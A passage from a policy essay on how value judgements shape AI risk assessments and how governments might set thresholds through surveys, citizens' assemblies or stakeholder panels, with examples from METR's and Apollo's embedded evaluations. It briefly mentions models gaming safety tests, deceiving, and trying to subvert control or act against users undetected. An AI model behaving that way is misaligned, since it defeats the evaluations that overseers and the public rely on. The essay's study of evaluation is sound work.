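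A local government's refusal can have little effect. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted against rezoning land for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle were to use. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks because it could not easily afford to lose. It received promises of about $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other local purposes. The money may well do some good, but it is hard to call the result consent when the board had already said no and the township settled under threat of a court judgment. A Swedish municipality would have had a legal veto and money to pay its own experts.

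Better siting rules could fix much of this, because the noise, water use and electricity bills are local and some town may be willing to accept them. They would do little about the dangers of the models, because a council that approves a data centre has no say over what the company trains there or how sure the company must be that a model is safe before releasing it. Some residents may oppose a centre because they fear AI itself, and enough refusals could slow the industry, but a single refusal mostly moves the computers elsewhere. If Saline Township had won its case, OpenAI could have trained the same model in Texas, and the township's residents would have faced the same risk from it.

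## Value choices inside AI risk assessments

Suppose a legislature decided that a missed danger was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so required companies by law to hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Evaluators would still have to estimate that chance for each model, which would involve value judgements that the law had not settled. Several of these judgements could determine whether a model passed.

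### From the test plan to the verdict

Suppose evaluators are testing whether a new model would help someone carry out a biological attack. All the figures in this example are invented.

Evaluators first choose which threats to study. In their review of open problems in AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies concentrate on what a model can do in a few areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, and give less attention to who will have access to the model and what tools it will be able to use. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately. If the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, a model with a 0.4% chance of causing one through a biological attack, 0.4% through a cyberattack and 0.4% through a loss of control would pass all three assessments. But if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.2%, so evaluators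 who combined them would hold the model back.

The evaluators also need a baseline. Many companies measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what was there before. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack was 0.5% before capable AI existed, is 2% with the models now on sale, and would be 2.6% with the new one. If the law allows a release to add at most one percentage point, the new model fails against the older baseline, where it adds 2.1 points, but passes against competitors' models, where it adds 0.6. In what researchers call the "boiling frog" problem, five companies could each add 0.6 points in turn and pass every time, while the yearly chance of an attack rose from 2% to 5%.

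Both baselines measure something useful. Comparing a model with its competitors shows how much danger one company could prevent by holding back alone. The older baseline shows how much danger the whole industry has added, which matters more to a government that can restrain every company at once. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to add no risk, so total risk cannot gradually rise.

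Next, the evaluators decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. Tests often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Suppose the model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question in 2% of attempts. Evaluators who try ten times have an 18% chance of seeing such an answer, and those who try 200 times have a 98% chance. More attempts cost money and may delay a safe model, so evaluators who stop at ten accept more missed dangers in return for a quicker release.

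Someone also has to choose the pass mark. For example, a 1% risk might correspond to a score of 60, give or take ten points, on a test of laboratory skills. A model that scores 55 passes if the mark is 60, but fails if the evaluators leave a safety margin and set the mark at 50. The European Union's Code of Practice requires a margin to allow for later improvements and for tests that don't bring out a model's full abilities, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out. Evaluators could work out the right margin from the official cost ratio only if they knew how likely each size of error was.

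Finally, the evaluators may find nothing. If they initially gave the model a 4% chance of having the dangerous capability, ten failed attempts reduce that chance only to 3.3%, which is still too high for release under the 1% rule. After 200 failed attempts, it is 0.07%. Evaluators could truthfully write "we found no dangerous answers" in both cases.

The US Department of Energy presumed Yucca Mountain suitable for nuclear waste until someone showed otherwise. Shrader-Frechette points out that in 1992 its scientists had to find the site either suitable or unsuitable and could not report an inconclusive result, although the peer reviewers had unanimously warned of uncertainties that standard statistics could not measure. An AI company that treats an inconclusive test as a pass likewise presumes its system safe until someone shows otherwise.

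### A speed-up of 1.97

In August 2026, an Anthropic assessment came very close to its threshold. The company had published a Risk Report that covered, among other risks, the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a factor above two plausible.

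METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

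Anthropic and METR had nearly the same number but described it differently. "Not yet" treats the threshold as uncrossed until the evidence shows otherwise, while "plausibly crossed" gives more weight to the harm of missing a warning. The choice of words probably did little harm this time, since METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low anyway, but it could matter much more when crossing a threshold obliges a company to stop. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even in cases they think "should not count", because people rushing to release a model will find reasons for an exception.

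### The case for keeping values out

One response is to report the figure of 1.97 with its uncertainty and leave the verdict to somebody else. MacGillivray (2019) defends this kind of value-neutral assessment in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He argues that philosophers who follow Rudner and Douglas picture assessors as accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, when an assessor's main job is to estimate how large a risk is.

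Douglas replied to Jeffrey that scientists make value judgements long before they have a probability to report. MacGillivray answers that scientists can try every reasonable method, instead of settling on one, and show how much the result varies. The pathologists who disagreed about the rat livers could have published one result that counted the borderline slides as tumours and another that did not. AI evaluators could likewise report a model's risk against both baselines.

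He also doubts that assessors can weigh the harms of error sensibly, because those harms depend on what people do with the assessment. Overestimating the danger from a model does little harm if the company adds monitoring, but much more if it cancels the release. Like Jeffrey, he adds that the same assessment may reach several users with different amounts to lose.

These are strong arguments against evaluators quietly shading their estimates towards caution or towards release. But MacGillivray applies them only to analysing and interpreting evidence. He accepts that choosing which risks to study and how to frame them involves values, so his defence doesn't cover the choice of threats, and probably doesn't cover the choice of baseline. He concedes that a full analysis of uncertainty takes a lot of resources, and that the effort should match the scale of the problem. With three options for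 each of the five choices in the biological example, evaluators would have 243 versions of the assessment. They could not run them all, and would have to decide which to put in the summary.

In older fields, official rules settle many of these choices, so individual assessors have less freedom than the philosophers suppose. MacGillivray acknowledges that whoever writes the rules then becomes responsible for weighing errors. AI evaluators have few such rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have merely trained their models to game the existing tests.

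### Disclosing the choices

If evaluators can't avoid value choices, they can at least publish them. Kevin Elliott and David Resnik defended this transparency model in 2014. Under it, scientists disclose the values that influenced their work so that others can take them into account. An evaluator might write that an AI model passed after ten attempts per question, and that the team stopped there because more testing would have delayed the launch.

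Elliott later drew up a taxonomy of transparency, because scientists can be open about different things, for different reasons and to different people. A regulator who wants to check an AI assessment needs the test questions and the model's answers. A member of the public may only need to know what the evaluators counted as a pass and why. An evaluator who published 300 pages of test results could satisfy the regulator but tell everyone else very little.

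Readers who know exactly what the evaluators chose may still be unable to correct for it. If the evaluators stopped after ten attempts, readers can't tell what the next 190 would have shown. Only someone with access to the model can find out, and before a release that is usually the developer or its chosen evaluators.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make its effects worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Evaluators who disclose that a developer pays them may also feel freer to be lenient, and readers may trust them too much because they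 disclosed it.

Companies may also prevent evaluators from publishing evidence that readers need. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason because helping competitors move faster could itself increase the danger. But the evaluators wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore could not check the judgements that the evaluators' values were most likely to have influenced.

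### Using the public's values or the client's

On the deference model, evaluators do not use their own values. Andrew Schroeder, whose idea of democratic values Fjørtoft applies to public agencies, argues that scientists should base their main findings on the values of the public or its representatives. He would have scientists set aside values that a democracy could not legitimately act on, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on false beliefs, so the values they use may differ from what a poll finds.

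Suppose many people want the strictest possible limit on AI because they believe that delay does no harm. An evaluator could ask how they would weigh false alarms against missed dangers if they knew that delaying AI might also delay new medicines. This is better than taking their first answer, but it gives the evaluator a lot of power, because one who thinks the public is too frightened of AI could dismiss almost any cautious value as a misunderstanding. A safer rule would let evaluators correct only specific factual errors and require them to publish each correction.

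The public also has no opinion about most of the choices in an assessment, such as whether ten attempts are enough. Evaluators can infer some of these choices from how much worse the public considers missed dangers than false alarms. If it considers missed dangers 99 times as bad, it would presumably want more than ten attempts. For other choices, Shrader-Frechette suggests that agencies and the public agree in advance on "default options", which assessors follow unless they have evidence against them. One default might be that an inconclusive test counts as a failure, which would have prevented the Department of Energy from treating uncertainty about Yucca Mountain as a point in the site's favour.

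Wendy Parker and Greg Lusk proposed in 2019 that scientists who provide climate information should use their clients' values when choosing methods. A city planning flood defences may fear underestimating future rainfall much more than overestimating it, so its advisers can choose methods that are less likely to underestimate it. This works well when the client bears the consequences of both errors, as the city largely does.

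An AI developer is not entitled to set the relative costs of false alarms and missed dangers. An evaluator who adopted the developer's cost ratio of 9 from the opening example would pass a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous, even if every test was honest and every calculation correct. The evaluator might also spend less time eliciting the model's capabilities and choose a baseline that makes the model look safer, and could defend each decision as good service to the client.

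Developers often influence assessments in other ways. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits described as external, even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Such arrangements may also push assessors towards quick numerical tests and away from slower studies of how people use a system. Proposed remedies in the review include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and rotation among assessors on a regulator's list.

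### Four ways to report the same result

The 1.97 estimate shows how far the approaches differ. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that the true factor is above two. The evaluator should raise the warning if a missed danger would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Approach | Cost ratio used | What the evaluator would write |
|---|---|---|
| Value-free assessment | None | "Our best estimate is 1.97, with a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2." |
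| Transparency | The evaluator's own, say 4 | "Anthropic has crossed the threshold. We consider a missed warning four times as bad as an unnecessary one. Anyone who would put this below 1.5 should conclude the opposite." |
| Deference to the public | The public's, say 99 | "Anthropic has crossed the threshold. By the public's weights, even a 1% chance would be enough." |
| Deference to the developer | The developer's, say 1 | "Anthropic has not crossed the threshold." |

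The value-free sentence is the most informative, but a company with an if-then rule needs a yes or a no, so someone has to decide whether 40% counts as a yes. It seems best to base that verdict on the public's values and print the 40% beside it, so that people with other values can reach their own conclusion. The evaluator would need to know the public's cost ratio to do this. Until someone finds that out, the next best option is for the evaluator to disclose its own ratio. The last sentence in the table is the worst, because a reader could easily mistake it for a plain statement of fact.

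### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

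OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of that promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

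No legislature has told these evaluators how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, so they have to judge for themselves what risk is acceptable. When METR called the risk from Anthropic's models low, it was partly making a value judgement. The Australian respondents who refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe might not call the same risk low.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disputed Anthropic's account of its threshold despite these ties. Still, people who work around AI developers may come to share the developers'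 sense of what counts as a normal risk, even without pressure. Many evaluators also entered the field because they feared AI, so their values could just as well be more cautious than the public's.

Both companies kept some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, and METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. How much the public loses has varied a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In the October assessment of Anthropic, most of the best evidence was missing.

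A developer may have valid reasons to keep some of this material secret, but it also wants the assessment to look good. A regulator with access to the full version could decide which passages were too dangerous to publish, and would have less reason than the developer to remove passages that were merely embarrassing.

Control over the scope may matter even more than control over the text. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. They planned to examine training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. OpenAI agreed that they could publicly explain the limits on their work, and they soon did. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex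 Meinke, said in December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. If that happens, OpenAI will have to decide whether to treat the lack of a finding as a reason for more caution or as permission to continue.

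## Procedures for setting the weights

OpenAI can make that choice alone because nobody has given it a rule for inconclusive results or a cost ratio from which to derive one. A government that wanted to set a legitimate ratio would have to decide who takes part, how to find out what weights they favour, how to turn their answers into one threshold, and how to make developers keep to it. Medicine has more experience than AI with some of these steps.

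### Who takes part

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds for AI (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts rated each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating | Who should give input? | Average rating |
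|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 | Universities and research institutes | 1.43 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| Companies alone now, governments later | −1.03 | AI companies | 1.12 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
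| | | The public | 0.66 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies mostly decide. Their support for mixed panels is harder to interpret because the survey did not ask how many seats each group should have. If developers and affected people had one seat each, a few companies would have as much say as everyone their models might harm.

The public's low rating may partly reflect the questions, which covered thresholds of every kind, including limits on the computing power used to train a model. Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to help. That worry is fair for limits on computing power, but much less so for judging how bad a death is compared with a delay. The experts may also have favoured people like themselves. Researchers got the highest rating for input, and about a quarter of the respondents worked in academia. Fewer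 than half of the 379 people invited took part.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone. They cite another survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risks. But a "third party" could be a regulator, an auditing firm or a jury of citizens, and the rival accounts differ on which it should be.

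A government could avoid allocating seats by choosing participants at random, which gives every citizen the same chance of taking part. However, a random sample will include few people from a small group. If 2% of the population were unusually exposed to a danger, an assembly of 150 would have about three such members. The organisers could recruit more of them, as survey researchers often do, but they would first have to decide who counts as unusually exposed.

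### What women accept from mammograms

People without technical training can weigh two kinds of error if asked a clear question. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) reports on a questionnaire sent to 800 American women in 1997 and analyses the answers of 479 who had never had breast cancer. One question was how many false positives they would accept for each life that screening saved, where a false positive meant a biopsy for a woman who turned out not to have cancer.

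Most of the women (63%) would accept 500 or more false positives to save one life, and 37% would accept at least 10,000. The researchers estimated the real number at between 30 and 200. Someone who accepts 500 considers a death at least 500 times as bad as a false positive.

The researchers checked whether the women misunderstood screening. None thought it removed the risk of dying from breast cancer. Their median estimate of the chance of a false positive over ten years of screening was 20%, close to the measured chance of a false positive that leads to a biopsy. Of the 76 women who had been through a false positive, 71% would still accept 500 or more false positives per life saved. This is good evidence that their tolerance did not come from failing to imagine what a false alarm is like.

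Screening can also find abnormal cells that would never have become dangerous, and most women with this diagnosis have treatment they may not need. The women knew much less about this harm than about false positives, and only 6% had heard of the condition. After reading a short explanation, 60% wanted to consider it when deciding about screening, whereas only 38% wanted to consider false positives. So people may answer confidently about the losses they know and change their minds when they learn of another. Anyone asking the public about AI would have to describe the less obvious losses on both sides, such as patients waiting longer for a medicine and fraud that nobody can trace to a model.

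The wording of the question also matters. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European study in which over 60% of 1,018 women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false positives for each cancer found. Their answers are consistent with those of the American women, because finding a cancer does not always save a life, and the European women might have accepted more than seven. But an official who mistook seven for the women's cost ratio would set a threshold of 13%, while a ratio of 500 gives 0.2%. To find someone's actual ratio, a survey has to keep raising the number of false alarms until the person refuses.

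Screening is also an easier case than AI because the same woman risks both errors. She might have an unnecessary biopsy or die of an undetected cancer, and she can weigh one against the other for herself. With AI, a person who would benefit from a system but be safe if it proved dangerous might accept far fewer false alarms than a person who would only be exposed to the danger.

### Patients' preferences in medical trials

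Researchers in the United States have used patients' stated preferences to calculate how strict a medical trial should be. Regulators usually approve a medical device only if a useless device would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing as well in the trial. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, call this threshold arbitrary and calculate the one that people with heart failure would prefer.

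In an earlier survey, patients chose between imaginary treatments that differed in how long they prolonged life and how often they caused complications or death. Researchers could infer from these choices how much of one outcome a patient would give up for another. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered a device that, if it worked, would give patients an extra year of life with marked physical limitations. Either way, it would add half a percentage point to the risk of dying within 30 days and ten points to the risk of complications.

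According to the patients' answers, these risks cancelled about 78% of the value of the extra year. If the extra year is worth 100 units, a patient loses 78 units when a regulator approves a useless device and misses a net gain of 22 units when the regulator rejects one that works. Wrongly approving the device is therefore about 3.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In the terms used for AI, the release threshold is a 22% chance that the device is useless.

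For a trial with 1,200 patients, that ratio implies a limit of 3.2% instead of 2.5%. The looser limit lets useless devices through slightly more often but raises the chance of recognising a good one from 80% to 83%. For the average patient, the expected loss from both errors falls by only about 2%. But patients' preferences differ widely. Those more willing to take risks, many of whom already had a heart device, would want a limit of 9.4%. More cautious patients would not want this device even if it worked, so the trial would be pointless for them. They can still refuse an approved device, whereas outsiders cannot refuse the danger from a released AI model.

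The ratio also depends heavily on the facts, even when the patients' values stay the same. If the device added 5 points to the risk of complications instead of 10, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 1, and at 12.5 points it would rise to about 10. A public body should therefore ask people to weigh concrete losses, such as deaths and months of delay, and let officials work out a cost ratio for each kind of danger. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also favoured separate risk thresholds for different kinds of harm, with an average rating of 1.22.

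Device makers, who would benefit from a looser standard, helped pay for the heart failure study. But the same method can produce stricter standards. *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a survey of 599 people on dialysis and a hypothetical new dialysis device. On average, the patients wanted the risk of bleeding limited to 1.2% and the risk of serious infection to less than 0.1%.

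Asking patients can also change which losses researchers count. Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, reviewed five American projects of this kind. In one, people with Parkinson's disease said pain mattered to them, although Parkinson's trials do not routinely measure it. The review also found that few manufacturers had used the method to set error rates, partly because good data on patients' preferences were scarce. The calculation is therefore feasible in medicine, but regulators there have little experience of being bound by the result.

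### Public deliberation on AI

Most people have thought less about AI releases than patients have about their own illness. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to make up for this.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has organised several forums on AI. In one, run with Meta and with results published in 2025, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should behave. They were willing to let agents remember earlier conversations as long as users had control and knew what was happening. In another, held in late 2025 and backed by several technology companies, about 500 people in India and the United States were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than making medical or financial decisions.

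These forums show that ordinary people in very different countries can discuss AI in some detail. But the discussions were about how products should work, and nobody asked participants how many safe models they would hold back to stop one dangerous one. The companies involved could obviously use advice on product design, but had less reason to ask when they should cancel a product. Respondents to the Australian survey did answer questions about this kind of trade-off, but they had no chance to deliberate first.

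An assembly's organisers could use a question much like the one in the mammogram survey. They might describe 1,000 future models, of which 20 are dangerous, and explain that each false alarm delays a useful model by six months and each missed danger leads to a cyberattack that closes a large hospital for a week. Members would then choose between two rules.

| | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released |
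|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 100 | 1 |
| Lenient rule | 30 | 4 |

The strict rule causes 70 more false alarms than the lenient rule and prevents three missed dangers, so a member who prefers it considers the attack at least 23 times as bad as the delay. The organisers can then change the numbers until the member switches to the lenient rule, and repeat the exercise with other losses, such as a delayed cancer drug or 50 deaths. Members do not have to estimate how likely any real model is to be dangerous.

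This would work less well for extinction. People can compare a delay with a closed hospital because they have some idea of both, but someone who calls extinction "a million times as bad" or "a billion times as bad" may mean little more than "very much worse". Some of the women who chose 10,000 false positives may have meant their number in the same way. For the worst dangers, an assembly could do better by discussing a few proposed thresholds and the likely consequences of each.

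### Turning three answers into one

Suppose three groups still disagree after deliberating. One wants a release threshold of 1%, another 5% and another 20%, so their cost ratios are 99, 19 and 4. Each common way of combining the answers gives a different threshold. The last column of the table shows what would happen to a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous.

| Rule for combining | Release threshold | Decision at 4% |
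|---|---|---|
| Any group can block a release | 1% | Hold back |
| Mean of the cost ratios | 2.4% | Hold back |
| Median | 5% | Release |
| Mean of the thresholds | 8.7% | Release |
| Hold back only if every group agrees | 20% | Release |

The two means differ even though they use the same answers. Averaging the cost ratios treats a false alarm as one unit of loss for every group, so the cautious group, which counts a missed danger as 99 units, dominates the average. If a missed danger were one unit for every group instead, the average cost of a false alarm would be about 0.1 units and the threshold would be 9.4%. The answers don't show which unit is right, because the groups said only how they compare the two errors, not how strongly they feel about either.

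Means also reward exaggeration. If the cautious group claimed a ratio of 9,999, the mean ratio would rise from 41 to 3,341 and the threshold would fall to 0.03%. If the thresholds were averaged instead, the bold group could raise the result from 8.7% to 35% by asking for 100%. The median would stay at 5% in both cases, which is a good reason to use it when participants have a stake in the outcome.

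But the median ignores how much each group has to lose. If only the group that wants 1% is exposed to the danger, its members are in the same position as the 400 people who lost the earlier vote. An organiser could count their answer three times, which would bring the median down to 1%, but would have to justify choosing three. The median also depends on whether the organiser counts groups or people. If 55% of the population belonged to the group that wants 20%, the median person would want 20%.

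Legislators, rather than statisticians, should choose how to combine the groups' answers, and they should do so openly, before anyone knows what those answers will be. The method can determine whether a model is released, and people who accept the political equality of citizens have reason to choose a different one from people who think those exposed to the risks should have the most say.

### Making the threshold hold

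The government should publish the cost ratio and the resulting threshold before evaluators test a model, so that nobody can quietly loosen them afterwards. If the threshold is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the evaluators estimate 6%, the developer would have to argue publicly for an exception.

The most tempting argument for an exception is the good a model would do, but the people who set the threshold may have already counted that good. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever defines a risk threshold should always take benefits into account. If the people who set the 5% threshold already allowed for faster medical research, a developer that cites medical research to excuse a 6% risk counts the same benefit twice. Only a benefit much larger than they had in mind would be a good reason to reconsider.

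Publication alone may not be enough. Raman and colleagues report that almost 97% of the experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) considered it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model breaches a threshold. Uuk and colleagues also found that several experts doubted that companies facing competition would do so. The obvious remedy is to let a regulator enforce the threshold on every company at once.

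The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly supported enforcement by governments (1.46), but were divided on whether current risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule that blocks any model above the threshold (0.00). A regulator could compromise by blocking such a model unless a separate body grants an exception and publishes its reasons. This would allow for judgement when the risk estimate is poor, but the developer would not be the one to exercise it.

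The people who set the weights should not also estimate the danger. At a meeting summarised by the OECD (2025), some experts stressed the difference between choosing a risk tolerance and assessing a risk. If one team did both jobs, it could approve a model by lowering either the cost ratio or the estimated probability of danger, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done.

A weakness of this separation is that an evaluator who knows the threshold is 5% can nudge an estimate from 5.2% to 4.9%. Keeping the threshold secret would prevent that, but then nobody could hold the government or the developer to it, and evaluators would not know how thorough to be. Publishing the threshold and having two teams estimate the danger independently seems better, although it costs more.

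A developer needs a way to appeal if it has new evidence that its model is safe, and so do people exposed to the danger if they have evidence that the evaluators missed something. These appeals are about facts, so they should go to a second team of evaluators. Anyone who thinks the cost ratio itself is wrong should also be able to challenge it, but a successful challenge should apply only to later models. Otherwise every developer with a failed model would try to reopen the value judgment behind it.

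The rules for appeals also trade false alarms against missed dangers. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, whereas a developer can still release a model after winning an appeal. The regulator should therefore wait for appeals before allowing such a release, with a deadline of perhaps a month so that opponents cannot block a safe model just by filing papers. If the model runs only on the developer's computers and the alleged harm is minor and reversible, the release could go ahead during the appeal.

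Finally, the weights need regular review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends that policymakers be able to change the value of a threshold and what it measures. The cost of a false alarm may fall once several similar models are on the market, or rise if a new model can do something no other can. The unit of measurement may also need to change. If companies began updating their models every day, a limit on the danger from each release would make little sense, and a limit on the danger from each company over a year might replace it.

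Reviewing the weights on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, is safer than reviewing them on request, because developers would push hardest for a review when they had a model waiting for release. A serious accident could still prompt an emergency review, although it may change only the estimated probability of danger and not the weights.

### Three possible designs

A government could combine these elements in several ways. In all three designs below, independent evaluators estimate the danger, the government publishes the threshold in advance, and a review takes place every two years.

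| | Agency with a survey | Assembly with a vote in the legislature | Stakeholder panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 5,000 adults chosen at random | 150 adults chosen at random, who meet for several weekends | Delegates from government, developers, research, civil society and exposed groups |
| How they express their weights | Choices between pairs of rules | The same choices, after questioning experts who disagree | Negotiation |
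| How the answers are combined | Median | Median, which the legislature accepts or rejects | A majority of all delegates and a majority of those from exposed groups |
| What gives the threshold its force | The agency's regulations, which courts can review | A statute | A condition of every developer's licence |

Defenders of developer discretion would object to all three procedures, because each applies one threshold to every company. They would probably object least to the panel, where developers have seats, and they could welcome the predictability of a threshold fixed for two years.

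The technocratic account fits the agency best. The agency's staff would write the questions, correct factual mistakes and turn the answers into a ratio for each danger, and courts could make them explain their reasoning. A technocrat might doubt that 150 lay people could stay calm after hearing about the worst dangers, and would think even less of the panel, because its threshold would depend on bargaining power and might imply a different value for a life from one danger to the next.

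On the democratic account, the assembly is the strongest candidate. Everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, the members hear both sides, and voters can remove legislators who accept a bad threshold. A democrat could use the agency's survey as evidence of what people want, but would deny that answering a questionnaire authorises officials to bind everyone else. The panel would fail to meet the standard of political equality, because its delegates have votes that other citizens lack and nobody elected most of them.

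Supporters of risk-bearer consent would reject both the survey and the assembly as they stand, because the median lets people who face little danger outvote those who face a lot. The panel gives exposed groups the power to refuse, but a delegate's agreement doesn't mean that the people they represent have agreed, and someone has to choose the delegates. Hansson would also ask what the exposed people receive in return for bearing the risk, and none of the three designs guarantees them anything.

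If the panel's delegates cannot agree, an interim threshold still has to apply, and whoever chooses it may in effect choose the final one. Delegates who want 1% have no reason to accept anything looser if the interim threshold is already 1%, and the developers have a reason to stall if it is 20%.

The assembly seems the best of the three for dangers that threaten nearly everyone, such as a loss of control, because almost all its members would be exposed to them. For dangers that fall mainly on a minority, the organisers could borrow from the panel by recruiting extra members from the exposed group and publishing their median separately. A legislature that chose a looser threshold than these members wanted would then have to explain why. The minority would have more influence than in an ordinary vote, but no veto.

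Chance is a bigger problem for an assembly of 150 than for a survey of 5,000. Two assemblies chosen in the same way could settle on different thresholds because of who happened to be picked or who spoke well. To check for this, a government could hold two or three at once, in separate places and with different experts. If their medians were close, such as 4% and 6%, the legislature could reasonably pick a number in between, but medians of 1% and 20% would show that neither was a reliable guide to what the public would want after deliberating.
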